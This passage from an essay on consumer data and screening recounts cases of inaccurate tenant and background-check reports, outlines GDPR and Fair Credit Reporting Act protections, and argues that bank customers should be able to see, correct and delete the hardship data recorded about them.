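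Taylor then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. One of them had checked her application for federal housing assistance and added charges against a third woman, Chantel Taylor of Florida. Another, PublicData.com, had a policy of not correcting its records when people reported mistakes.

A short label can be even harder to challenge. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of her apartment complex used screening software called CrimSAFE, which reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but didn't show the manager what it was. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager turned him away, and Arroyo didn't have enough information to contest the decision.

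Both cases involve criminal records, so they can't show how often companies misuse hardship data. But a label such as "vulnerable" could be passed on in the same way. A lender might treat it as a sign that someone won't repay, and a criminal who obtained a list of vulnerable customers would know whom to target.

Existing rules offer some protection. The GDPR generally prevents organisations from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on consumers either to notify the person or to keep strict procedures for accuracy. Employers must tell candidates that they will run a background check and notify them if it may lead to a decision against them.

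Rubel and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the US rules. Some background-check companies say the law doesn't cover them, and employers often fail to give the required notice. The law also doesn't specify when people must receive notice, so it may come too late for them to correct a mistake. Rubel and colleagues argue that people have a claim to information about such systems, regardless of any material harm, because they need it to understand their situation and act on their own values.

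This suggests that customers should be able to see, correct and delete the hardship data a bank has recorded about them. A bank that publishes exactly what earns leniency also tells thieves what to claim, but it can show each customer their own record without publishing the details of its filter.

The bank can also record less. An instruction such as "ask before blocking pharmacy payments under $100, until 30 June" is enough for the fraud filter and doesn't mention diabetes. The customer should be able to see the reason for the instruction, or they would have the same difficulty as Arroyo in challenging a mistake. The bank's lending department doesn't need to see the instruction or the reason.
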